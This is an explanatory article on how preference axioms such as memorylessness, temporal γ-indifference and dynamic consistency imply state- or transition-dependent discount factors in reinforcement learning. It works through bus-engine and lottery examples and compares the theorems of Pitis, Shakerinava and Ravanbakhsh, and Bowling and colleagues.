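# State- and transition-dependent discounting: what preference axioms imply about the discount factor in reinforcement learning

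## What is a discount factor, and what does it mean to derive one from preferences?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The discount factor, usually written γ, is a number that sets how much a reward counts when it arrives one step later rather than now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step from now and 8.1 two steps from now. Most work in the field uses a single discount factor for a whole task, chosen by the person who sets up the task. Since 2019, several researchers have instead derived the discount factor from preferences. They start with what someone prefers, require those preferences to meet a few consistency conditions, and work out what kind of discounting follows. The resulting factor may change from one step to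 the next.

### Rewards, returns and the Bellman equation

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means the present state contains everything from the past that helps predict the next state and reward. A transition is one step of interaction, consisting of a state, an action and, in most versions, the next state. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

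*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Each period, a manager either keeps or replaces a bus engine whose mileage is low or high. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time its mileage then becomes high. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 in either state and returns the mileage to low. The discount factor is 0.9.

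Suppose the manager keeps a low-mileage engine, which wears, then keeps it for another period, then replaces it. The rewards are 1, 0.2 and −0.5. The return is their discounted sum:

1 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9² × (−0.5) = 1 + 0.18 − 0.405 = 0.775

Working backwards gives the same number. The last step is worth −0.5. The last two are worth 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.25, and all three are worth 1 + 0.9 × (−0.25) = 0.775. At every step, the return equals the next reward plus γ times the return after that reward.

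Chance enters because the manager does not know when the engine will wear. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is therefore the expected return from that state, and it inherits the backwards rule. If the policy picks action a in state s, then

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and P gives their probabilities. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For the policy "keep at low mileage, replace at high", it gives values of about 5.34 and 4.31, and no other policy does better. Keeping a worn engine for one extra period would bring 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31, or about 4.08, which is less than 4.31.

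If the discount factor changes to 0.5 and everything else stays the same, keeping the worn engine forever is worth 0.4 and replacing it is worth only about 0.23, so the manager should never replace it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives an example with three routes, in which the second is best at a discount factor of 0.9 and the first is best at 0.2. Because changing the discount factor can change which choice is best, it is part of the agent's objective.

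### The usual reasons for a constant factor

Kaelbling and colleagues wrote that γ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite.

Discounting keeps total reward finite. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step forever and a reward of 2 at every step forever both add up to infinity, so their totals cannot be compared. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 10 and 20. Discounting also makes the Bellman equation easy to solve by applying it repeatedly to a guess at the values. With the same factor, two guesses that differ by at most 1 will differ by at most 0.9 after one pass, and further passes bring every guess closer to the same answer. These are good reasons to use a factor below one, but they do not favour a particular factor or require the same one everywhere. A factor that varied between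 0.5 and 0.9 would also keep the totals finite and make the guesses converge.

The interest-rate reading comes from economics, where the factor stands for a person's impatience. As Rawat recounts, the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived a single factor strictly between zero and one in 1960 from two conditions. The first is a preference for earlier rewards over otherwise equal later ones. The second is stationarity, which means that preferences depend on relative delays and not on calendar dates. Economists therefore treat the factor as a fact about a person, whereas people who build reinforcement learning systems often just tune it. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that the economic derivations carry over to reinforcement learning. Most of them assume outcomes without chance. They also concern streams of consumption or income, and some assumptions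 that are natural there need not hold for an agent choosing actions under uncertainty.

The discount factor can also be read as a probability of survival. Suppose that after each step everything stops with probability 1 − γ (one in ten at γ = 0.9), whatever the agent does. A reward k steps ahead then arrives with probability γᵏ, so the expected undiscounted total of rewards equals the discounted sum. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) sets out this identity. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) leave the discount factor out of their definition of a Markov decision process, because one can add discounting by replacing each stopping probability T with 1 − γ(1 − T), which multiplies the chance of continuing by γ.

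The identity holds only if the chance of stopping is the same in every state, which is often false. Suppose the bus company sells one in ten of its low-mileage buses each period but half of its high-mileage ones, and the manager stops caring about a bus when the company sells it. The matching discount factor is then 0.9 for low-mileage buses and 0.5 for high-mileage ones. So the most concrete of the three readings gives a state-dependent discount factor even in a fairly ordinary case.

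In practice, people have sorted tasks into two kinds according to whether they end. A task that ends by itself, such as a game of chess, is called episodic, and the usual objective is the plain sum of rewards up to the end, with γ = 1. Controlling the heating of a building has no natural last step, so it is a continuing task, and γ is set to a constant below one. Both kinds can be written in the same notation by giving the episodic task a final state that repeats forever and gives zero reward, but somebody still has to pick one γ for the whole task. Pitis granted that a fixed γ had worked well for games and other tasks with clear objectives, but objected that nobody had shown it to be suitable for general use, for instance as a model of what people want.

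### Preferences over lotteries

A discount factor has to be derived from something that contains neither rewards nor discounts. The theorems start with a person, or a designer acting for one, who compares ways things could go. In most versions, the person compares whole trajectories. In Pitis's version, the person compares prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy, with all the chance events still to come.

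Knowing that someone prefers A to B and B to C doesn't tell us whether they prefer B to a coin toss between A and C. We therefore need their ranking of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and not just their ranking of sure outcomes. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved what follows if the ranking of lotteries obeys four axioms.

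Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the person prefers.

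Independence is the axiom that people have found hardest to accept. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) illustrate it with an example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana is offered a choice between two identically weighted coins. The first gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the second gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Independence implies that this person must prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by supposing that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. The choice makes no difference if it shows tails, and the apple is better if it shows heads. This argument is persuasive, at least for someone who cares only about the outcome and not about the risk they took to get it.

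Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking obeys the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u with two properties. First, one lottery ranks at least as high as another exactly when its utility is at least as great. Second, the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The function u is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that any other function with both properties has the form k × u + b, where k is a positive number and b is any number.

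An example shows how much freedom that leaves. Take A as the best outcome, C as the worst, and set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. By continuity there is some mixture of A and C that the person finds exactly as good as B. Say it is a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C. Then u(B) has to be 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, so multiply everything by 20 and add 5:

| | A | B | C | Even chance of A or C |
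|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20u + 5 | 25 | 19 | 5 | 15 |
| u² (not allowed) | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two rows represent the same preferences. In both, B has a higher utility than an even chance of A or C, and the same utility as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C (in the second row, 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 = 19). Squaring the first row's utilities keeps A above B and B above C, but it puts the even chance above B, so the squared utilities represent different preferences.

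Temperature works the same way. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so it makes no sense to call one day twice as hot as another, but a rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five on either scale. In the example, the gap from A to B is three sevenths of the gap from B to C, whether one computes it as 0.3/0.7 or as 6/14. The preferences determine the ratios of gaps but not the zero point or the size of the unit. If two utility functions rank all lotteries the same way, one must be the other stretched by some k and shifted by some b. The derivation of the discount relies on this fact, with the discount factor as k and the reward as b.

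### From utilities to rewards

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives every trajectory a utility, but it doesn't require the utility of a long trajectory to be related to the utilities of its parts. Reinforcement learning needs much more structure. It rests on what Richard Sutton named the reward hypothesis, the claim that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward.

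One can force the utilities into that shape at once. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward for a step could simply be the change in utility when that step is added to everything before it. The trouble is that such a reward depends on the entire past, so an agent would need a complete memory to compute it. For the reward to depend on the latest transition alone, the preferences must also be consistent over time, in a sense that the various theorems spell out differently. With that addition, the utility of any trajectory obeys

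u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is a transition, h is the continuation after it, and t·h is t followed by h. A trajectory with no steps has utility zero. The utility of t·h is the reward for t plus the product of the utility of h and a factor that depends on t.

This is the backwards rule for the return with γ replaced by γ(t). If the factor is the same for all transitions, the rule gives the ordinary discounted return. If it is zero for some transition, nothing after that transition counts, which is how an episode ends. Newer work, such as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), on agents that choose partly at random, starts from Pitis's version, in which the factor depends on the state and action.

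In the bus engine example, suppose the rewards are still 1, 0.2 and −0.5, but the discount factor is 0.9 for the step taken at low mileage and 0.5 for the step of keeping a worn engine, as it would be if the company sold its buses at the rates imagined above. Working backwards, the last step is worth −0.5, the last two are worth 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.05, and all three are worth 1 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = 0.955. With a constant factor of 0.9, the total was 0.775. The total is higher now because the replacement cost is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 instead of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

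## How do consistent preferences lead to a discount that varies by transition?

The formula u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) follows from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one further condition, roughly that the past should not change how a person ranks possible futures. Pitis, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, and Bowling and colleagues each proved a version of this. They disagree about what people should compare, and their discount factors depend on slightly different things.

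### The proof from memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a controlled Markov process, which is a Markov decision process without rewards. A person ranks lotteries over its finite trajectories. The process only determines which trajectories are possible, and the theorem holds whatever their probabilities.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone allow preferences that depend on the past. Suppose an agent goes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each, and the designer wants one press of each colour. The better button in the second room is the colour the agent didn't press in the first. These preferences are consistent, but the agent has to remember its first press to know which button is better. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example with this structure from David Abel and co-authors.

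Memorylessness excludes such preferences. Write τ·L for the lottery L with the trajectory τ placed in front of each of its outcomes. The axiom covers every state s, every trajectory τ that ends in s, and all lotteries L and M that start from s:

τ·L is at least as good as τ·M exactly when L is at least as good as M.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find it reasonable that the state in a Markov process should contain everything needed to compare futures as well as to predict them. If it doesn't, the designer can often add what is missing. For example, the two-room preferences satisfy the axiom once the description of the second room includes the colour of the first press.

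The proof begins with a utility function u from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. We can add any constant to u, so we choose the one that makes u zero for the empty trajectory, in which nothing happens. The empty trajectory counts as the same outcome in every state, so the person must not care which state they are in when nothing happens. After this, we can still choose only the unit of u.

Now fix one transition t, which leads from s to s′, and consider only lotteries that start from s′. We can score such a lottery L by its own utility, u(L), or by the utility it has with t in front, u(t·L). Both scores are expected utilities. If L gives trajectory g with probability p and trajectory h otherwise, then t·L gives t·g and t·h with the same probabilities, so

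u(t·L) = p u(t·g) + (1 − p) u(t·h)

By memorylessness, both scores put the lotteries from s′ in the same order. They are therefore two utility functions for the same preferences, and one must be a positive affine transformation of the other. Call the stretch γ(t) and the shift r(t):

u(t·L) = r(t) + γ(t)u(L)

Setting L to the empty trajectory gives r(t) = u(t), so the reward for a transition is the utility of that transition on its own.

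Conversely, if utilities obey the formula, placing t in front of two lotteries multiplies both utilities by the same positive number and then adds the same reward to both, so their order stays the same. Repeating this for each transition of τ in turn gives memorylessness.

The discount γ(t) can vary by transition because we applied the uniqueness theorem to each transition separately. Each application produced its own stretch and shift, and no axiom links the stretches for different transitions.

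The bus engine shows this with numbers. Suppose, as before, that the factor is 0.9 for keeping a low-mileage engine and 0.5 for keeping a worn one. The manager compares two ways to go on from high mileage:

| | Replace now | Keep once, then replace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| After keeping a low-mileage engine (r = 1, γ = 0.9) | 0.55 | 0.955 | 0.405 |
| After keeping a worn engine (r = 0.2, γ = 0.5) | −0.05 | 0.175 | 0.225 |

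In all three rows, the manager prefers to keep the engine once more, as memorylessness requires. The gap shrinks by a tenth in the second row and by half in the third. Memorylessness constrains only the order of the continuations, not the size of the gaps, so it allows both reductions.

### How far the reward and the factor are unique

Subtracting the formula for one lottery from the formula for another removes the reward and leaves a ratio of gaps:

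γ(t) = (u(t·L) − u(t·M)) / (u(L) − u(M))

Preferences fix the ratios of utility differences, so they determine γ(t) unless every continuation after the transition t is exactly as good as the empty trajectory. In that case the ratio is zero over zero, and any value of γ(t) is consistent with the preferences.

The rewards are unique up to a common positive multiple, but only because we set the utility of the empty trajectory to zero. If we add a constant c to every utility, the reward for t has to rise by c(1 − γ(t)) to keep the formula true. The increase is the same for every transition only if the discount factor is constant. In the bus example, adding 10 to every utility raises the reward for a step with factor 0.9 by 1 and the reward for a step with factor 0.5 by 5, but the preferences don't change. Two designers with the same preferences could therefore write down quite different rewards.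 This freedom remains in Pitis's version, where every prospect runs forever and there is no empty trajectory to set to zero.

The uniqueness of γ also depends on hypothetical comparisons. Completeness requires the person to rank trajectories that begin in different states, even though a running agent never gets to choose its current state. Suppose the bus manager compared only trajectories with the same starting state. We could then double the utility of every trajectory that begins at high mileage, as long as we also doubled the rewards for steps taken from high mileage, halved the factor for the step that leads there, and doubled the factor for the step back to low mileage. The manager's rankings would stay the same, but the factor for wearing out a low-mileage engine would be 0.45 instead of 0.9. Choices between trajectories with the same starting state are therefore not enough to measure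 γ uniquely.

### The affine-reward decision process

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a controlled Markov process with a reward and a positive multiplier for each transition an affine-reward Markov decision process. The utility of three transitions in a row is

r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃

If every multiplier is one, this is the undiscounted sum of rewards.

This form needs far fewer numbers than a list with a separate utility for each trajectory, which would be necessary without memorylessness. The bus engine has five possible transitions. A kept engine with low mileage either stays at low mileage or wears to high mileage, a kept engine with high mileage stays at high mileage, and an engine can be replaced in either state. Ten numbers, two for each transition, are enough to calculate the utility of a trajectory of any length.

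The agent can also ignore its past when choosing what to do. Suppose it has followed τ to its present state and τ′ is what happens next. The total utility is u(τ) + γ(τ)u(τ′), where γ(τ) is the product of the factors along τ. Since u(τ) and γ(τ) are already fixed and γ(τ) is positive, the policy that maximizes the expected utility of τ′ also maximizes the expected total. Heavy discounting along τ shrinks the future's contribution to the total but doesn't change which action is best. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, provided that every policy has a well-defined value, which requires a separate argument when the future is endless.

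### Strength of preference as an axiom

Bowling and colleagues derive the same formula from an axiom about the size of the gaps. They first show how to express strength of preference without using utilities. Suppose someone prefers A to B α times as strongly as C to D, which in utilities means

u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D))

Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + α turns both sides into expected utilities:

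1/(1+α) u(A) + α/(1+α) u(D) = 1/(1+α) u(B) + α/(1+α) u(C)

The person is therefore indifferent between a lottery that gives A with probability 1/(1+α) and D otherwise, and one that gives B with probability 1/(1+α) and C otherwise. We could check this by asking the person about the lotteries alone.

Temporal γ-indifference applies this to a transition t. For all A and B, the preference for t·A over t·B must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B. To write this as an indifference between lotteries (shown by ~), let p be the probability 1/(1 + γ(t)). Then

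p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A

In the bus example, let t be the step of keeping a worn engine, with factor 0.5, so that p is ⅔. Let A be "keep once, then replace" and B be "replace now". The left side is worth ⅔ × 0.175 + ⅓ × (−0.5) = −0.05, and the right side is worth the same, ⅔ × (−0.05) + ⅓ × (−0.05) = −0.05. If the factor were one, the chances would be even, and the manager would be indifferent to which continuation came after the extra step.

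Replacing B with the empty history in the axiom proves the formula u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A).

Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, preferences satisfy memorylessness exactly when they satisfy temporal γ-indifference for some function γ. This is a good answer to the objection that temporal γ-indifference assumes the discount function that the theorem was supposed to derive. Their statement of the equivalence allows a factor of zero, but their proof assumes a positive one. The proof needs this assumption because a zero factor makes all continuations equally good after t, whereas memorylessness preserves any preferences between them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) covers the zero case by rewording memorylessness so that each event either preserves the ranking of continuations or makes the person indifferent between all of them.

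Memorylessness is thus the easier axiom to judge, and temporal γ-indifference is better for stating which discount factors to allow. Bowling and colleagues allow only factors from zero to one, but the upper limit is an extra assumption, since memorylessness permits any positive factor.

Their setting also differs in that it has no states, and a transition consists of an observation and an action. People rank lotteries over all finite histories of such pairs, including histories that cannot happen in the agent's environment. The goal is defined before the environment, which then limits what the agent can achieve, so the same preferences carry over to a new environment. The theorem also covers histories of what the designer observes. If the designer sees more than the agent does, the reward and discount factor can depend on things hidden from the agent.

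### Why Pitis compares prospects

Pitis doubts that people can rank trajectories without further assumptions, because a trajectory contains only what happened and not what might have happened. Suppose one driver overtakes a lorry on a blind bend, meets nobody and arrives a minute early, while another waits behind the lorry and arrives on time. The first trajectory is better if we judge the outcome but worse if we judge the decision, and to judge the decision we would have to know what the first driver would have done about an oncoming car. Someone who hasn't settled on a standard might prefer either trajectory to the other, depending on how they look at it, which violates asymmetry, the requirement that nobody strictly prefers both A to B and B to A. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), Pitis extended the doubt to independence,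 because people often consider what could have happened when they evaluate what did.

Ranking policies alone doesn't work either, because which policy a person prefers can depend on where the agent is. If two regions have no path between them, one policy may do better in the first region and another in the second. Pitis therefore includes the starting state in each prospect.

I think the objection to trajectories has very little force for someone who cares only about what happens, once their preferences cover lotteries. Such a person can rank the lucky overtaking above the wait and still reject overtaking as a policy, because the policy yields a lottery that includes the crash. The objection is stronger when a researcher shows people recordings of behaviour and asks which is better, since they may be judging the decision rather than what happened. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024)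 deals with a related ambiguity about recordings that stop midway. In its model, a person prefers one partial trajectory to another when they prefer the lottery of futures they expect to follow it. This makes the person's beliefs about the future explicit, but it doesn't settle how they should judge a near miss earlier in the recording.

Pitis concedes that people would find it hard to express preferences between prospects. An agent only chooses between prospects that begin in the same state, so comparing prospects across states requires a thought experiment in which one chooses behind a "veil of ignorance", before knowing which state one will be in. Pitis suggests that a designer is in a somewhat similar position, because they can set the agent's internal state but may not know exactly which history that state corresponds to.

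Finite trajectories are also mathematically simpler than prospects. If the states and actions are countable, so are the finite trajectories, and the original von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies directly, whereas the set of prospects is uncountable. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give this simplicity as an advantage of their approach, along with needing only one new axiom.

### The proof from dynamic consistency

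Pitis adds three conditions to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to get the formula. One of these, Markov preference, requires that the ranking of prospects not depend on the time or on earlier events. It serves much the same purpose as memorylessness, and Pitis offers several ways to justify it. One is to consider only choices at the very start. Another is to treat it as a design constraint, since many agents see only the current state. A third is to construct states for which it holds, by grouping together histories that end in the same state and leave the person with the same ranking of future policies. In the two-room example, this splits the second room into "after red" and "after blue". The construction always works, but it may produce uncountably many states even when the original process has only a few.

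Irrelevance of unrealizable actions means the person is indifferent between two policies that produce the same behaviour from a given state, even if the policies differ in states the agent never reaches. In the 2023 paper, Pitis defines a prospect as the random process a policy produces, so two such policies give the same prospect and the separate axiom is no longer needed.

Dynamic consistency links plans to later preferences. Write T(s, a) for the lottery over next states after action a in state s, and aΠ for the policy that takes action a and then follows Π. For any two policies Π and Ω, the axiom is:

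(s, aΠ) is better than (s, aΩ) exactly when (T(s, a), Π) is better than (T(s, a), Ω).

Bowling and colleagues describe a familiar failure of this kind. Someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, so they plan to wait for the $110. After 100 days, they want to change the plan because they would rather have $100 at once than wait another day for $110.

The proof follows the same lines as before. Fix s and a, and score each continuation policy Π by U(s, aΠ), its utility before the action, or by the expected value of U(s′, Π), its utility after the action. Dynamic consistency makes both scores rank the policies in the same way. Both are expected utilities, because one can mix two policies by tossing a coin to decide which to follow. One score must therefore be a positive affine transformation of the other:

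U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

E is the expected value over next states. The stretch and the shift can depend only on the state and the action, because those are what we held fixed.

The same proof works when the agent cannot randomize. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis restricts the axioms to deterministic policies and has nature draw one of them before the agent starts. The discount factor again depends on the state and action.

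| | Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Bowling and colleagues | Pitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of preference | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Lotteries over finite histories of observations and actions | Lotteries over prospects |
| Added to the four axioms | Memorylessness | Temporal γ-indifference | Markov preference, irrelevance of unrealizable actions, dynamic consistency |
| γ may depend on | State, action and next state | Observation and action | State and action |
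| Values allowed for γ | Above 0 | 0 to 1 | Above 0 |

### Why the next state can drop out

An example shows why dynamic consistency prevents the discount factor from depending on the next state. Suppose an action leads to x or y with equal probability, and the discount factor is 1 for arriving in x and 0.25 for arriving in y. Plan P is worth 0 in x and 2 in y, and plan Q is worth 1 in x and 0 in y. The action's reward is the same under both plans, so we can ignore it.

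| | Worth in x | Worth in y | After the action | Before the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q in x, P in y | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

"After the action" means that the agent has acted but nobody has yet seen whether it is in x or y. The person then averages the two columns with a weight of 0.5 each, which gives 1 for P and 0.5 for Q. Before the action, each weight is also multiplied by its factor, giving 0.5 × 1 for x and 0.5 × 0.25 for y. With these weights, Q is higher, at 0.5 compared with 0.25 for P.

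This person would choose Q, take the action and then want to switch to P without having learned anything new. That is a good reason to accept dynamic consistency here. The rankings before and after the action agree for every pair of plans only if the two sets of weights are proportional, which requires the same factor for x and y.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoid this restriction because their version of memorylessness compares only lotteries that start from the same state. It applies once the agent is in x or in y, but not while the next state is unknown. Bowling and colleagues let any history follow any transition, so their axiom also covers lotteries that begin with different observations. As a result, their discount factor depends on the present observation and action but not on the next observation. Starting from trajectories can therefore still lead to Pitis's restriction if the axiom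 applies while the next state is unknown.

The best plan is the same either way, because the agent sees whether it is in x or y before it acts again and can follow Q in x and P in y. This combination does best in each state, so it ranks first for any positive weights. The reversal affects only plans that do badly somewhere, as P does in x and Q does in y. It matters when someone has to choose between two imperfect policies, or when the agent cannot tell x from y and must use one plan for both.

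The reversal also disappears if the factor of 0.25 stands for a three-in-four chance that everything stops on the way into y, and we count stopping as a possible result of the action. The agent then reaches x with probability ½, reaches y with probability ⅛, and stops with probability ⅜. After the action, P is worth ⅛ × 2 = 0.25 and Q is worth 0.5, the same as before it. A designer who accepts dynamic consistency can therefore still make the chance of stopping depend on the next state, by putting it into the transition probabilities. If the factor instead means that the person cares less about whatever follows y, nothing stops and the reversal remains.

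*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* contrasts the state-action discount factor with Martha White's earlier proposal, which lets the factor depend on the next state as well. White's form is more general, but Pitis's theorem supports only the state-action factor when preferences must also be consistent while the next state is unknown.

### What would make the factor constant

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that a stronger axiom, additivity, makes every factor equal to one. Take two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state, lotteries L and M that start there, any other lotteries N and K, and any probability p. Additivity requires that

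p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N is at least as good as p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

exactly when the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Memorylessness is the special case in which τ₂ is empty and N equals K, since independence then lets us remove N and K.

To see why the factor must be one, take a continuation h whose utility is not zero. An even chance of h or the empty trajectory is obviously as good as an even chance of the empty trajectory or h. Additivity lets us put t in front of the first item in each lottery. An even chance of t·h or the empty trajectory is then as good as an even chance of t or h. In utilities, and after doubling both sides, this gives

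r(t) + γ(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h)

and so γ(t) = 1.

Under additivity, a better beginning followed by a better ending always beats a worse beginning followed by a worse ending. This plausible condition can fail when the discount factor varies. Suppose two steps lead to the same state. The risky step earns 2 and has a factor of 0.5, and the safe step earns 1 and has a factor of 0.9. The risky step is better on its own, and an ending worth 4 is better than one worth 3.9. Yet the risky step followed by the better ending is worth 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, while the safe step followed by the worse ending is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.9 = 4.51. If the factors are the chances of surviving each step, the risky step becomes less attractive as the value of what follows grows.

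Additivity rules out every kind of discounting, including the ordinary constant kind. To get one common factor without fixing it at one, we need a condition that compares steps with other steps and never with the absence of a step. Bowling and colleagues prove a lemma that suggests such a condition. It concerns two transitions, t and t′, and two continuations, A and B:

½(t·A) + ½(t′·B) ~ ½(t′·A) + ½(t·B)

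The person doesn't mind which step comes before which continuation, as long as each step and each continuation remains equally likely. Bowling and colleagues derive this for factors of one, but the algebra works for any common factor. Writing out the utilities and cancelling the rewards leaves

(γ(t) − γ(t′))(u(A) − u(B)) = 0

So if the person prefers A to B or B to A, the two factors must be equal. When any history can follow any transition, requiring this for all pairs of transitions gives one factor for the whole task. In a process with states, the condition makes sense only for transitions that end in the same state, so by itself it makes factors equal only among transitions that share an end state. Shakerinava and colleagues get a constant factor more directly, by requiring temporal γ-indifference with the same γ for every event.

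Economists also needed a condition close to memorylessness, Koopmans's stationarity axiom. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (Bastianello and Faro, 2019) restates his axioms and illustrates stationarity with a job candidate who is indifferent between two universities' salary offers. A new law then delays both jobs by a month and pays her the same compensation in the meantime, whichever she chooses. Under stationarity, she is still indifferent.

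Stationarity allows the discount factor to vary, but Koopmans also assumed time separability: if two streams are the same from the third period on, their ranking must not depend on what that shared part is. The choice between the risky and safe steps violates this. If each is followed by the same second step, with a factor of one and no reward, the risky step is better when the rest is worth 1 (2.5 against 1.9) and the safe step is better when the rest is worth 4 (4.6 against 4). Variable factors appeared in economics long before 2019. Pitis credits Richard Meyer (1976) and Larry Epstein (1983) with similar formulas, derived under assumptions that kept the factor from exceeding one.

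Bastianello and Faro also give an example that casts doubt on a constant discount factor when outcomes are uncertain. A firm can invest in solar power or in coal. Solar will receive a subsidy of 10 if the Democrats win the next election, and coal will receive it if the Republicans win. The manager considers the two results equally likely and is indifferent between the investments. Then the government postpones the subsidies by a year, and the Republicans promise every firm a tax cut worth 7 in the meantime if they win. Solar now brings 10 in the second year if the Democrats win, or 7 in the first year if the Republicans win. Coal brings both amounts if the Republicans win and nothing if the Democrats win. The strong form of stationarity, which yields a constant factor, requires the manager to remain indifferent, but a cautious manager might well prefer solar.

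Bastianello and Faro accommodate this manager's preferences by giving up ordinary probabilities, but a varying discount factor can do so within expected utility. Suppose the rewards equal the payments, and the factor is 0.9 after a year with no income and 0.5 after a year with an income of 7. Solar is then worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 0.9 × 10 = 8, and coal is worth ½ × (7 + 0.5 × 10) = 6. The subsidy counts for more after a lean year, which is an ordinary preference. It is consistent with memorylessness because more money is still better than less after either kind of year.

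## What values can the discount take when the future has no end?

All the theorems allow positive discount factors up to one, but they differ on whether they allow zero or factors above one. None allows a negative factor, which would reverse every later preference, as if two chess players swapped colours mid-game. To model such a swap, we would have to record the player's current colour in the state.

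### A factor of zero

Suppose the bus manager sells the bus and doesn't care how the new owner treats the engine. This indifference violates memorylessness, because a manager who prefers replacing a worn engine to running it must still prefer replacing it after the sale. The preference can be arbitrarily weak, so a discount factor of 0.000001 satisfies the axiom, but zero doesn't.

Temporal γ-indifference allows a discount of zero, since with γ(t) = 0 the axiom reduces to t·A ~ t·B. Bowling and colleagues' theorem equating this axiom with memorylessness therefore fails at zero. A counterexample has two steps, a with reward 1 and discount factor 1, and z with reward 0 and discount factor 0. Doing a twice is worth 2 and doing it once is worth 1, but after z both are worth 0. These preferences satisfy temporal γ-indifference but violate memorylessness. The error doesn't affect their main theorem,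 because its proof divides only by 1 + γ(t).

Under the reworded axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues, an event must either preserve all preferences between continuations or make all continuations equally good. They call the second kind of event terminal. With ordinary utilities, we could get the same result by keeping only half of the original axiom: if L is at least as good as M, then t·L is at least as good as t·M. This lets a step erase preferences but not reverse them. Since a step multiplies all differences in utility by the same number, a step that erases one strict preference erases them all.

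Theorems with states often don't need a discount factor of zero. Pitis represents the end of an episode by a final state that repeats forever, where every policy has the same result. For Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, the discount factor is arbitrary when every continuation is as good as stopping, so we may set it to zero. Both solutions fail if the state at the end of one task also belongs to another task. Suppose the last move of one game leads to the opening position of the next. The choice of moves from that position matters to someone who starts there, but not to a player who counts only the game just finished. We then need either a discount factor of zero or a second copy of the opening position.

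### Factors above one

Backgammon played for money often uses a doubling cube, which lets a player offer to double the stake before rolling the dice. If the opponent accepts, the pieces stay where they are, but the gap between winning and losing grows from 2 (+1 against −1) to 4 (+2 against −2). If the state records the board and who may double next, an accepted double is a step with reward 0 and a discount factor of 2. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* calls actions with a factor above one "amplifying" and gives investments as an example.

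The economists Meyer and Epstein ruled out factors above 1 by assuming that every trajectory one can write down has a utility, and that all these utilities lie within fixed bounds. If a step has a factor of 1.2, placing it before two continuations whose utilities differ by 1 increases the difference to 1.2. After 13 repetitions of the step the difference is more than 10, and after 26 it is more than 100, so enough repetitions will exceed any fixed bounds.

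Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, describes a version of Epstein's result in which people have continuous preferences over endless streams of consumption and the factor must be strictly below one. If two streams share the same consumption x for the first n periods and then differ, both approach "x forever" as n grows, so by continuity the gap between their utilities must shrink to zero. That gap equals the factor for x raised to the power n, times the gap between the utilities of what follows the shared periods, so it shrinks to zero only if the factor is below one.

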